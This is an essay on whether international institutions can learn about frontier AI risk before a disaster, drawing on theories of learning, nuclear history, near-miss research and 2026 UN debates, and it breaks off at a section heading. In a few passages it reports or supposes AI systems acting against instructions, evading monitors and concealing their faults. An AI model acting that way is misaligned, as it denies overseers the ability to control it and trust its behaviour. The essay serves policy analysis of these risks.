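# How international institutions might learn about frontier AI risk before a catastrophe

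## What it means for an international institution to learn

International institutions are the standing organisations and agreements through which states handle shared problems. Examples include the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Several have taken up the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some of these risks resemble those of older technologies, such as the risk that an AI system helps someone build a biological weapon. A less familiar risk is loss of control, which covers any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Scientists and AI companies have forecast catastrophes of both kinds, but none has yet occurred. Scholars of world politics have long asked whether institutions can change their beliefs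 and rules before such damage happens.

At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that some leading companies' AI systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He asked for international agreements and a shared way of reporting AI incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be kept safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

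A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his country would have no part in any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported his remark alongside Secretary-General António Guterres's plea for independent oversight. By late November, Guterres had added a deadline to his plea, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The next day, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the draft would confirm that the UN has a part to play in hosting talks between governments about civilian uses of AI. The United States and the European Union objected even though the resolution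 would not be binding.

Experts have forecast a danger that no disaster has yet confirmed, and states must decide whether to accept binding commitments. If they act early, they must rely on weak evidence, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late. This problem is called the evidence dilemma. To escape it, institutions would have to learn from something short of catastrophe, and it is not obvious what learning means here.

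### Belief and policy

Political scientists have used the word "learning" so loosely that Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, called the subject a conceptual minefield. By Levy's definition, people learn when interpreting something they have experienced or observed changes their beliefs, changes their confidence in those beliefs, or gives them new beliefs, skills or procedures. A diplomat who used to put the chance of losing control of an AI system at one in a thousand and now puts it at one in twenty has therefore learned something, even without a wholesale change of belief. The experience doesn't have to be a disaster. Bar-Siman-Tov, in *Adaptation and Learning in Conflict Management, Reduction, and Resolution*, uses Levy's definition to explain how protracted conflicts wind down, and lists disaster, new information that casts doubt on current beliefs, and past success among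 the things that prompt learning.

Policy can change without learning. A government may change course because an election brought in a new party or an ally pressed it to, even if nobody has changed their mind about the danger. Leaders may also change their minds without changing policy. Bar-Siman-Tov, extending a scheme of Levy's, sets out four steps from experience to new policy. Leaders interpret an experience and their beliefs change; they come to think that their objectives require a new policy; they deal with the obstacles to adopting it and build wide agreement; and political institutions mobilise the support to carry it through. The process can stop at any step, so Bar-Siman-Tov insists that anyone who credits a new policy to learning must demonstrate the connection.

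Levy also separates causal learning, about what leads to what, from diagnostic learning, about one's situation and what others want or can do. A minister who comes to believe that a certain way of training AI systems makes them deceptive has learned causally. Discovering that the rival government is also frightened would be diagnostic learning, and it may help a treaty more.

A learner in this sense can still be wrong. Harry Truman over Korea, Anthony Eden over Suez and Lyndon Johnson over Vietnam all invoked the "lessons of Munich", where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938. Levy judges that such inferences often influence policy far more than ordinary rules of evidence warrant. Institutions could also draw the wrong lessons about AI, for example if a harmless event alarmed them or if they felt reassured after luck prevented serious harm.

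The usual terms for how deep a change goes, simple and complex learning, come from *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (Nye, 1987). In simple learning, new information changes the means an actor uses but not its goals. For example, a commuter who keeps getting stuck on the ring road starts leaving home at seven. In complex learning, new information leads the actor to reorder its goals as well as its means. The commuter works out how many evenings the drive has taken up, decides that they matter more than the bigger salary, and takes a job nearby. A government that patches security holes in its national AI programme to help it win a race has engaged in simple learning. The learning is complex if the government concludes that winning is worth little when nobody can control the resulting AI.

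Ernst Haas (1991), in *When Knowledge Is Power*, was stricter. He reserved "learning" for cases where an organisation questions the theory behind its programmes and redefines its purpose, and called anything less adaptation. His running example is the World Bank, which aimed to rebuild Europe in 1945, to spur industrial growth in developing countries by 1955, and to eliminate poverty by 1975. If the Bank had simply added each task to the previous ones, it would have adapted. To count as learning, the new purposes had to follow from a new theory of development that explained how industry and infrastructure served the poor. Haas thought that the Bank eventually learned in this sense, and that most of the UN did not.

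### Who does the learning

When we say that an institution has learned, we mean that certain people have changed their beliefs and the routines they leave behind, and it matters which people they are.

A leader can learn alone, sometimes quickly, but the government may not learn too, and it may even keep the leader ignorant. Levy cites Lloyd Etheredge's argument that Washington failed to learn from the Bay of Pigs, the botched invasion of Cuba in 1961, partly because telling the truth was personally risky for subordinates. Bar-Siman-Tov, following the political scientist Janice Gross Stein, holds that for a government to learn, the new view has to become established in the central agencies and a dominant political coalition has to commit to it.

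An international organisation's staff may learn before its member states do. They tend to learn from an epistemic community, a network of experts who share causal beliefs and policy aims and whom governments consult under uncertainty. In *Learning to Learn*, Haas and Haas (1995) examined how thirteen international organisations had responded to environmental problems since 1987. They judged that only two, the UN Environment Programme and the World Bank, had fully learned, and that the World Meteorological Organization and the World Health Organization had partly learned. Full learning was rare partly because of how they defined it. Officials had to recognise that problems were more complicated than they had supposed and reorganise their work accordingly, so becoming more worried was not enough.

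Haas and Haas also set a political condition, which is that a coalition of an organisation's most powerful members must adopt and promote experts' ideas for them to take hold. Endorsement by many weak states is not enough. On that view, the committee vote of November 2026, over American and European objections, is poor evidence that the UN has learned anything, whatever the merits of the text.

Even a government that has learned thoroughly may be no safer when the danger arises between rivals. Jeffrey Knopf (2018) makes this point in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* against Kenneth Waltz, who thought that nuclear weapons are so obviously destructive that they make any leader cautious. Knopf replies that leaders have to learn the physical effects of the weapons, which Knopf calls factual learning, and then draw conclusions about policy, which is inferential learning. The same facts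 lead some people to infer that states must abolish the weapons, others that forces must give neither side a reason to strike first, and others that superiority is worth having.

If one side builds for stability while the other builds for superiority, the first side's caution will not keep the peace. The stability that Waltz predicted therefore depends on leaders in all the relevant states drawing similar inferences, and Knopf adds that accidents and miscalculation could defeat them even then. This is why Knopf emphasizes shared lessons, building on Nye, who traced US–Soviet arms control to several ideas that the two sides held in common. Bar-Siman-Tov argues that each side must also notice when the other learns, because a side that fails to notice may be less likely to learn itself. Shared learning thus means that rival states come to hold the same belief about a danger, and that each knows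 the other does. Sharing facts does not guarantee this, since two governments could read the same test results, showing that an AI system evades its monitors, and one could conclude that both should slow down while the other concludes that it should develop advanced AI first.

The international bodies that might learn about AI risk are mostly new. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how Guterres convened a UN advisory body in 2023, all 193 member states adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024, and the UN created two permanent bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has 40 experts who assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is where states look for common ground. Roughly, the Panel is for factual learning and the Dialogue is for sharing the inferences. The Security Council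 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries with its own AI principles, might also learn. None of these bodies starts from agreement. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) concludes that governments and companies lack consensus on the risks, the safeguards, and who should set them.

### Three tests

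Three questions distinguish these strands, for a missile crisis as well as a UN resolution: did stated beliefs change, did rules change, and did the change outlast the attention that produced it? The first question is about stated beliefs because nobody can observe unstated ones. Officials have reasons to say things they do not believe, so a statement that goes against the speaker's interests, or that appears in private papers as well as in speeches, is better evidence than a communiqué.

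Beliefs can change without any change in the rules. Between 1944 and 1951, influential people seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international organisation, according to a history by Zaidi and Dafoe summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). The United States proposed a version of this, the Baruch Plan, at the United Nations. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance and refused, and the organisation was never created.

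An institution can also change its rules without changing its beliefs. Ten of the thirteen bodies that Haas and Haas studied introduced environmental impact assessments, but in most cases a small environmental unit with no leverage over the rest of the organisation carried them out, and everyone else worked as before. Much of the change was a response to pressure. After 1987 the public expected UN agencies to show green credentials, and the agencies feared losing turf to one another.

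How long a change in methods or beliefs lasts is a separate question. Haas regarded the peacekeeping methods that the UN developed around 1956, under Dag Hammarskjöld, as a real gain in authority, though he classed it as adaptation rather than learning. Thirty years later that authority was gone, and the secretary-general's leadership was, in Haas's view, all but invisible, though he allowed that successes in 1988 might reverse the trend. But a belief can last for generations with little to justify it. Levy gives the example of the "Copenhagen complex", in which the memory of Britain's seizure of the neutral Danish fleet in 1807 influenced German decisions for a century.

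The World Bank comes closest to passing all three tests. In the early 1980s American campaigners warned that Bank-funded projects in Brazil were contributing to the destruction of the Amazon rainforest and, with the US government, pressed the Bank's board to pay attention. Barber Conable, the Bank's president, first created an environmental department, which the operational divisions could ignore, and then placed environmental staff inside those divisions. From 1989 the Bank required impact assessments on all its major projects. By 1994 it had added nearly two hundred environmental specialists, many of whom took a broader view of development than the economists and engineers already there. That record covers only five years, but Haas and Haas expected any international order built on agreed knowledge to stay stable for perhaps a decade, so the third test can hardly require more than that.

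### The nuclear comparison

Most arguments about learning and AI eventually draw on nuclear history. Hatz reviewed 43 works that take lessons from it and found the same reasons for the comparison recurring: both technologies have peaceful and destructive uses, both could harm whole societies, and both arrived during a contest between great powers. Policymakers and executives make the comparison too. Guterres has proposed an AI counterpart to the IAEA, and Altman has cited the agency as a precedent.

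The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons fails in important ways. Governments built the bomb, but companies build most notable AI models. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count 51 notable machine-learning models from firms in 2023 and two from governments. An agreement between states therefore affects most developers only indirectly. Intelligence agencies can also watch for the movement of reactors, fuel and centrifuges in a nuclear programme, whereas an AI model is software. Once a developer releases it openly, anyone can copy it and cheaply remove its guardrails with a little further training. Klyman and Piliero see one fortunate similarity, in that advanced AI needs scarce physical chips much as a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. But they find no counterpart in AI to the line between civil and military nuclear work. A power station can run without bomb-grade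 fuel, whereas an AI system that helps a scientist find a new drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, thinks this last contrast makes the nuclear past look better than it was. Most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line ran, and when states settled them, they did so by negotiation. Röhrlich also doubts Klyman and Piliero's claim that nuclear governance was simply a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Several of the founders believed that nobody could stop the weapons from spreading. The IAEA opened only in 1957, twelve years after the bombings, and President Eisenhower had proposed it partly to promote civilian nuclear technology and to shape the new world order.

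Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy need not be close to be useful, because nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, warnings such as the Baruch Plan, and proof that serious people once considered very radical proposals. A stronger reason to use it in studying how institutions learn is that the United States and the Soviet Union had to learn about a kind of war that had never happened, one between two nuclear-armed states. Their beliefs about it came from tests, calculations and near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but caused little or none. Forecasters of AI catastrophe work from similar evidence, but they have no equivalent of Hiroshima, and many of the writers Hatz reviewed note that the world has no agreement on AI's dangers like the one that followed 1945. Nuclear cases may therefore make learning without a disaster look easier than it is. There has also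 been only one nuclear age, so its lessons cannot be tested against a comparison case.

Scholars who study this record and similar ones fall into roughly three camps. Some hold that institutions learn only from shocks. Dan Reiter's *Learning, Realism, and Alliances* (1994) proposes that lessons tend to come only from high-impact events such as large wars and economic depressions. Others, including Haas and Haas, think that institutions can learn gradually, though they rarely do, as experts come to agree on causes and officials use that knowledge in negotiations and daily work. The third camp doubts that ignorance is the problem, since a government may understand a danger and still refuse to give up a lead or to trust a rival to do the same.

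## The view that institutions learn only from shocks

People who think that institutions learn only from shocks can point to a long list of laws and treaties that followed disasters. In March 1989, for example, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska and spilled oil. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, credit the spill with ending a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. People in Washington already knew that tankers could run aground, so they learned little about shipping from the accident, but it made inaction much harder to defend.

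Institutions can easily put off acting on harm that has only been forecast. Companies that would have to pay for precautions know it and can object, but the people those precautions would save do not know who they are. Officials also have more problems than they have time for, so forecasts compete for their attention with things that have already gone wrong. A disaster weakens all of these obstacles at once, and on this view nothing milder does. If so, warnings about frontier AI will have little effect until an AI system causes serious and obvious harm.

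### How a disaster leads to new rules

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984, in a book about how problems reach a government's agenda. Thomas Birkland later defined it narrowly enough to measure. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it harms a particular place or group or reveals that such harm is possible. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

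A problem must first get officials' attention, and Kingdon thought it usually needs a push to do so. According to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a worsening statistic sometimes provides that push, as the count of US opioid deaths did in the early 2000s, but officials often ignore such figures. A sudden disaster is harder to ignore, and because everyone hears of it at once, nobody has time to play it down.

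After a disaster, people look for someone to blame. The disaster exposes a failure of policy, but officials would rather call it bad luck. DeLeo and colleagues report that events have more influence when officials can claim that nobody could have foreseen them, because blaming chance rather than human error leaves officials freer to act. Officials may be unable to make that claim about an AI disaster, since many scientists and company leaders have publicly predicted one.

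The argument over blame is also an argument over what the problem is. Birkland has questioned whether focusing events make a problem clearer, as their name implies, because they give material to advocates both for and against a change. After a school shooting in the United States, rival camps promote their own accounts of the cause. These shootings get plenty of attention, but DeLeo and colleagues note that they seldom change policy.

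New rules also require a proposal that someone has already worked out. In Kingdon's model, problems, solutions and politics develop separately, as three "streams". Experts and campaigners may refine a solution for years while no official is interested. When a disaster makes the problem urgent and the political mood is favourable, a "policy entrepreneur" who has been waiting to promote the solution can join the three streams. The solution has to exist beforehand because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design one (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016).

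The opportunity, which Kingdon called a window, does not last. Cairney and Zahariadis observe that most windows close before anyone uses them. Public concern tends to fall once people see what a solution would cost. Reformers therefore have only as long as the press and public are still thinking about the disaster and the recovery.

This account explains why rules often change after disasters, but it does not show that only disasters change them. DeLeo and colleagues cite research on floods and other hazards suggesting that a single event rarely opens a window for policy change. Windows tend to open as experience accumulates over several events, including some in neighbouring places. A new law is also poor evidence of learning, because many laws passed after disasters just give more money to existing programmes without any assessment of whether those programmes work.

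### Reiter's test on small powers

Kingdon and Birkland studied domestic politics, mostly American. In *Learning, Realism, and Alliances*, Reiter applied a similar idea to relations between states. He expected states to draw simple lessons from large wars about which policies succeed and which fail. He tested this by asking whether small powers' experience in the previous world war explained the alliances they chose in peacetime during the twentieth century. The competing explanation was balance-of-threat theory, which holds that states look for allies when other states threaten them.

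Wartime experience was a very powerful predictor. The level of international threat had only marginal effects, and these may even have been the opposite of what balance-of-threat theory predicts. Norway and Sweden, for example, were both neutral in 1939 and both faced the Soviet Union after 1945. Germany invaded Norway in 1940, and Norway joined NATO in 1949. Sweden escaped the war and stayed out of NATO until 2024, when it joined in response to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

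Reiter's result does well on two of the three tests, because policy changed and often stayed changed for decades. The evidence on the third, whether beliefs changed, is less direct because the statistics measure what governments chose, not what they thought. The study also compared the influence of world wars with that of threats, rather than with that of smaller events. It therefore supports the claim that governments learn a great deal from shocks, but leaves open whether they learn from anything else.

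Institutions may also learn the wrong lessons from a shock. If small powers paid more attention to the last war than to the dangers in front of them, they held firmly to lessons that may have been poor. A government that lived through one AI disaster might likewise spend thirty years guarding against a repeat of it while the technology changed.

### Whether people learn from lucky escapes

If institutions learn only from shocks, they should learn little from near misses. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, found that a near miss can even make people bolder. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission, depending on the version of the story, succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and both ratings differed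 significantly from that of the manager whose mission failed.

Dillon and Tinsley then had people choose between options that carried different risks. Everyone saw data on the chance of failure, and one of two groups also read a paragraph about near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option.

Dillon and Tinsley considered whether people might have been reasoning correctly, since someone who has crossed a frozen pond ten times has some grounds for trusting the ice. They concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. After an AI incident that engineers contained in time, a minister could likewise keep quoting the same estimate of the risk but worry about it less.

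Expertise may do little to stop near misses from making people complacent. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes experiments in which members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters decided how much hurricane insurance to buy. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss bought less than those who had not, and some bought none. They were also less willing to evacuate when another hurricane threatened.

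The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) summarises a later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, in which people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The same facts may support either interpretation, so whoever explains an incident to the public has considerable influence over what the public learns.

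Behaviour in real hurricanes matches the experiments less closely. PreventionWeb, a United Nations website about disaster risk, describes research on people in South Carolina who evacuated prematurely for Hurricane Bertha in 1996. That experience played only a minor part in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached. A false alarm differs somewhat from a near miss, but the finding is a reason not to assume that choices in a laboratory predict choices in a storm.

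These studies all concern individuals, whereas an organisation can set up routines that correct for its members' complacency. The evidence on organisations is mixed. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) examined organisations that launch rockets into orbit and found that they learned more from failed launches than from successful ones. What they learned from failure also faded more slowly, and the size of the failure affected how much they learned. This is good evidence for the value of failure, but there have been many failed launches, and the industry can recover from losing a rocket.

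Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, found that US airlines whose earlier accidents and lesser incidents had many different causes later had fewer accidents, apparently because investigators faced with varied causes looked beyond easy explanations such as pilot error. This variety mainly benefited specialised airlines, while airlines with a broader range of business learned more from the experience of others. These results suggest that organisations can learn things from a varied series of modest incidents that they might not learn from one large accident.

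By 2016 fatal accidents were so rare that US airlines had little choice but to learn from smaller events. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) put the risk at 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. It found that airlines improved after their own accidents and those of competitors. Near misses led to changes only if the danger was obvious, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). Airlines took fires and ice on the wings seriously because both had caused crashes. They paid less attention to an aircraft that rolled along the runway when it should have been stationary, an example from Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), because that had not yet caused an accident.

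So the strict version of the view is false for airlines, which do learn from some events that hurt nobody. But they overlook events like the rolling aircraft, which is worrying for AI. Nobody has yet seen a catastrophe in which humans lost control of an AI system, so every near miss of that kind resembles the rolling aircraft more than the iced wing. Peter Madsen also told The Daily Universe that airlines take more notice of near misses than any other industry in the world, and it would be surprising if a group of rival governments did better.

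### The argument applied to AI

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March 2026 by Chatham House, a policy institute in London, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues make the fullest case for expecting AI rules to come from a crisis. They think experts have shown plenty of foresight about AI, but hardly any powerful government or company gains by acting on it. The United States hosts many of the leading companies and has no incentive to accept international limits when it could regulate at home. China will not agree to inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Smaller countries fear losing access to the technology, so they have little interest in strict rules.

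Regulators are also short of money and expertise. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while one industry estimate puts capital spending by the largest cloud-computing companies in 2026 at $527 billion. They doubt that better summits or clearer principles can overcome these obstacles. A crisis might, because it shortens the time for decisions, makes it harder for any one party to block them, and leaves the parties worse off if they do nothing than if they coordinate.

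They test the idea on three crises. The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies together, and people understood quite well how the losses spread from bank to bank. Central banks and finance ministries could act at once. Governments then made the G20, a group of large economies, their main forum for economic coordination. They also turned an existing body into the Financial Stability Board and agreed new bank capital requirements, known as Basel III. Both bodies still matter almost twenty years later, though poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them.

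WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix for the underlying flaw two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain centralised its response to cyber crises afterwards, but Wilkinson and colleagues found that little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

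The COVID-19 pandemic was the deadliest of the three crises, with estimates of excess deaths running from about 19 million to 36 million, but it produced the least change. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that it left few or no lasting arrangements for dealing with similar threats. Governments competed for vaccines and accused each other, the origin of the virus was in dispute, and in many countries scientific advice became a partisan matter. An AI crisis could easily have the same result. If it hurt one great power more than another, the less affected one might see an advantage in it.

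Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that states should prepare now. They recommend drafting treaties in separate modules, so that negotiators can pick the parts that suit the crisis, and agreeing in advance on "red lines" that would trigger a response. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would get formal emergency powers and the money to use them. Companies would build shutdown mechanisms into their systems. Governments would set up private channels to each other and rehearse joint investigations into the cause of an incident.

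The historical argument is weaker than the practical advice. All three cases are crises, so they cannot show how often states reach agreement without one. Some of the supporting details suggest that states can make progress before a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues say that WannaCry clarified what states may not do in cyberspace, but a UN expert group had begun to develop the relevant norms by 2015, two years before the attack. Their example of a treaty text prepared in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbon coolants. The draft was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it, and Wilkinson and colleagues mention no disaster that changed governments' minds.

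They do not want a crisis, and they call their approach "explicitly second-best" to reaching agreement before one. Some campaigners go further. John Sherman, a former director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has openly hoped for an event bad enough to prove the danger.

### When warning shots have led to agreements

Sherman was hoping for what is usually called a warning shot, a serious but survivable AI incident that reveals a larger danger. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, reviewed past events to see when similar shocks had led to international agreement. It identified five conditions that help: a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main powers' interests align, and a workable solution is available.

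| Event | International result | What helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, United States, 1979 | No treaty; a voluntary system of safety reviews | The harm stayed within one country, whose own regulators could fix the faults |
| Discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | The Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Years of UN groundwork; industry had profitable substitutes; Washington backed a strong treaty |
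| Chernobyl reactor disaster, Soviet Union, 1986 | Two binding conventions within five months | Fallout crossed borders from an obvious source; the IAEA could convene both blocs and draft treaties |
| COVID-19 pandemic | A binding pandemic agreement in 2025, without direct enforcement powers or US participation | A disputed origin, rivalry between the United States and China, and competition for vaccines |

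The severity of an accident does not alone determine how institutions respond. The 2011 Fukushima reactor accident received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international scale for nuclear events, but it led only to a non-binding action plan. The Option Space views the response to COVID-19 somewhat more favorably than Wilkinson and colleagues do, because it counts the pandemic agreement as a real but limited achievement. Both attribute the disappointing response to politics more than to doubt that the pandemic was serious.

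With so few cases and five overlapping conditions, nobody can say which conditions are necessary, and The Option Space offers its list only as a rough guide. It also uses "warning shot" very broadly. Scientists discovered the ozone hole by measuring the atmosphere, and the Montreal Protocol built on a hypothesis that chemists had published in 1974. If a measurement counts as a shock, the claim that institutions learn only from shocks means little more than that they respond to striking news, which people who believe in gradual learning could accept. The claim is distinctive only if a shock has to involve harm, and then the Montreal Protocol is evidence against it. So are the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty, which The Option Space mentions as agreements that states negotiated before any major disaster.

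AI has already produced one harmless surprise. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022, and The Option Space traces several policies, including the first AI safety institutes and amendments to the EU's AI Act, to the alarm and excitement that followed. Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park ended in a non-binding declaration. On this evidence, a demonstration of what AI can do may be enough to prompt new institutions and changes in domestic law, but not a treaty.

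### Shocks that come too late or that nobody can read

Learning from a disaster requires that people survive it with the power to act. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that losing control of AI systems far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction, and that loss of control is the default outcome if companies build such systems soon. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose views on AI are among the most pessimistic. But their case for acting before a disaster does not depend on extreme pessimism. Waiting for a major shock is a bad policy if there is even a modest chance that nobody could respond after the first one.

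Defenders of the shock view can answer that smaller disasters will probably come first. The Option Space sets aside whether they will, though it suggests that one is increasingly likely. Institutions will get some practice if AI failures grow gradually worse as systems become more capable. But if the most dangerous systems are also good at concealing what they do, there may be few visible failures before a very large one. We can't tell from the historical record which will happen, because past disasters involved technologies such as oil tankers and reactors, which cannot conceal their own faults.

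Even if a disaster is survivable, institutions might not be able to tell what caused it. Swedish nuclear workers detected the radiation from Chernobyl within two days, and investigators could trace it to a Soviet reactor. The Option Space contrasts this with an AI system that disrupts financial markets or a power grid. The cause could be the model itself, careless deployment by a company, misuse by an attacker, or an unexpected interaction between systems. Each party would have an interest in blaming another, and most of the evidence would be on private companies' servers.

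Harm might also arrive too slowly to focus anyone's attention. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even COVID-19 was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it unfolded over months in many places and experts had expected a pandemic. It dominated the news and the work of Congress, but by the time of their study it had led to little learning that would help with similar hazards. If people gradually handed over decisions to unreliable AI systems, there might likewise be no single event that made the danger clear.

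The experiments on near misses add another difficulty. If engineers stop a misbehaving AI system in time, one official may conclude that disaster was close and another that the safeguards work. The AI incidents of 2026 can be read both ways. Governments could also understand a warning and keep racing to develop AI anyway, because of their interests more than a failure to learn.

Wilkinson and colleagues partly answer these objections by advising that work start before any shock arrives. Barnett and Scher recommend something similar with a different goal. They want states to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, so that it is available if governments ever decide to use it. Governments could adopt either plan without agreeing today that a halt or a treaty is necessary, as long as they agree that they might one day want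 one.

This kind of preparation is a form of early learning. Wilkinson and colleagues say that for a draft treaty to be usable, states would need to settle its main obligations, its language and the outline of its enforcement in advance. To do that, governments would have to come to share some beliefs about which AI systems are dangerous and what would count as an emergency, and they would be basing those beliefs on forecasts, tests and other people's disasters. Anyone who recommends this work and thinks it feasible has dropped the claim that institutions learn *only* from shocks and holds the more plausible view that shocks are often needed to turn existing knowledge into binding rules.

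However, if rivalry and commercial pressure are strong enough to block a treaty, they may also block serious preparation for one. Governments might agree to workshops and draft texts but avoid measures that would constrain them, such as inspections or a tested procedure for shutting systems down. A draft text that commits nobody would be weak evidence of learning compared with funding, legal powers and access to companies' systems.

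Preparation can fail even when institutions have learned from a relatively small shock. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, which killed far fewer people than COVID-19 would, the members of the World Health Organization revised the International Health Regulations in 2005 to strengthen countries' duty to report outbreaks. The revised rules were still in force when the coronavirus appeared, but many governments acted independently.

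## The view that institutions can learn gradually, through science and negotiation

People who think institutions can learn gradually focus on the period before the first AI disaster, when only research or argument can persuade governments that one is possible. They accept that disasters speed up learning, but they argue that institutions often learn most of the lessons beforehand from experts and negotiators, and sometimes learn without any disaster.

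### How experts come to influence governments

The standard account of this process is Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Peter Haas, who wrote the study of thirteen organisations with his father, Ernst Haas, wanted to explain how governments decide what their interests are when they do not understand a problem.

The process begins when politicians are uncertain about a technical question. Their experience of predicting rivals and votes does not help them work out what a gas does in the stratosphere, so they turn to specialists, who explain causes and predict the effects of different policies. This advice can change what a government wants, since a minister who learns that a popular product causes cancer has a reason to restrict it. Some specialists take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, where their way of seeing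 the problem becomes routine. Specialists abroad pick up the same ideas through conferences, journals and joint research, and press them on their own governments. If enough governments agree, they may write the ideas into a treaty or build an organisation around them. Cooperation can then continue after the balance of power that first supported it has shifted.

Peter Haas counted specialists as an epistemic community only if they shared values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. If new findings undermined their causal beliefs, he expected them to withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. In disputes over whaling, the biologists who studied whales formed an epistemic community, but the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners did not. A whole profession does not qualify. Economists as a whole share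 methods but not a programme, while a narrower group such as the Keynesians shares both.

Many researchers who study loss of control would probably meet this definition, but AI researchers as a whole would not, because they disagree about how likely loss of control is. Such disagreement can weaken their influence. Peter Haas observed that governments tend to settle a question on political grounds when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions.

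Peter Haas did not claim that experts usually prevail. Studies of American science policy had found that scientists had little influence and soon lost it, and other research had found governments as reluctant to give up autonomy on technical matters as on security. He also granted that officials often need a crisis before they notice how little they understand. But he pointed out that research can create the crisis, when a finding reaches the news and the public demands action. The theory explains why governments listen to experts who agree with one another, but governments could listen just as closely to a mistaken consensus.

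The evidence for the theory also covers less than the theory claims to explain. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) found that most research since 1992 had looked at groups of scientists, one case at a time. Researchers who pick a case because experts mattered in it cannot tell how often experts fail.

### How an idea reached a rival

For AI, the most important step in this process is the spread of an idea from one great power to another. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, studied this step in nuclear arms control. He argued that a group of American experts played a key part in creating the understanding of arms control that the two superpowers came to share. Leaders had no war between nuclear powers to learn from, so they relied on these experts' theories and models.

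One of their conclusions was that missile defences could make war more likely. If one side could shoot down some of the other's missiles, the other would build more, and in a crisis each might fear that waiting would leave it unable to retaliate. This reasoning is not obvious, and when the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1967, Kosygin rejected it and said that defensive weapons were moral. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

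Adler described the process as a kind of evolution, in which a government selects one set of ideas from several competing ones, keeps it, and spreads it through negotiation. He also found that the American experts were divided into several factions, which shared some common ground against their intellectual and political rivals. This is encouraging for AI because it suggests experts can influence a treaty without agreeing on everything.

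The treaty changed the rules for thirty years. It is harder to show that Soviet leaders had changed their beliefs. Some of them may have accepted the American theory, but the Soviet government also had reason to fear losing an expensive race in missile defence, and that fear alone might have led it to sign.

### Gorbachev and his advisers

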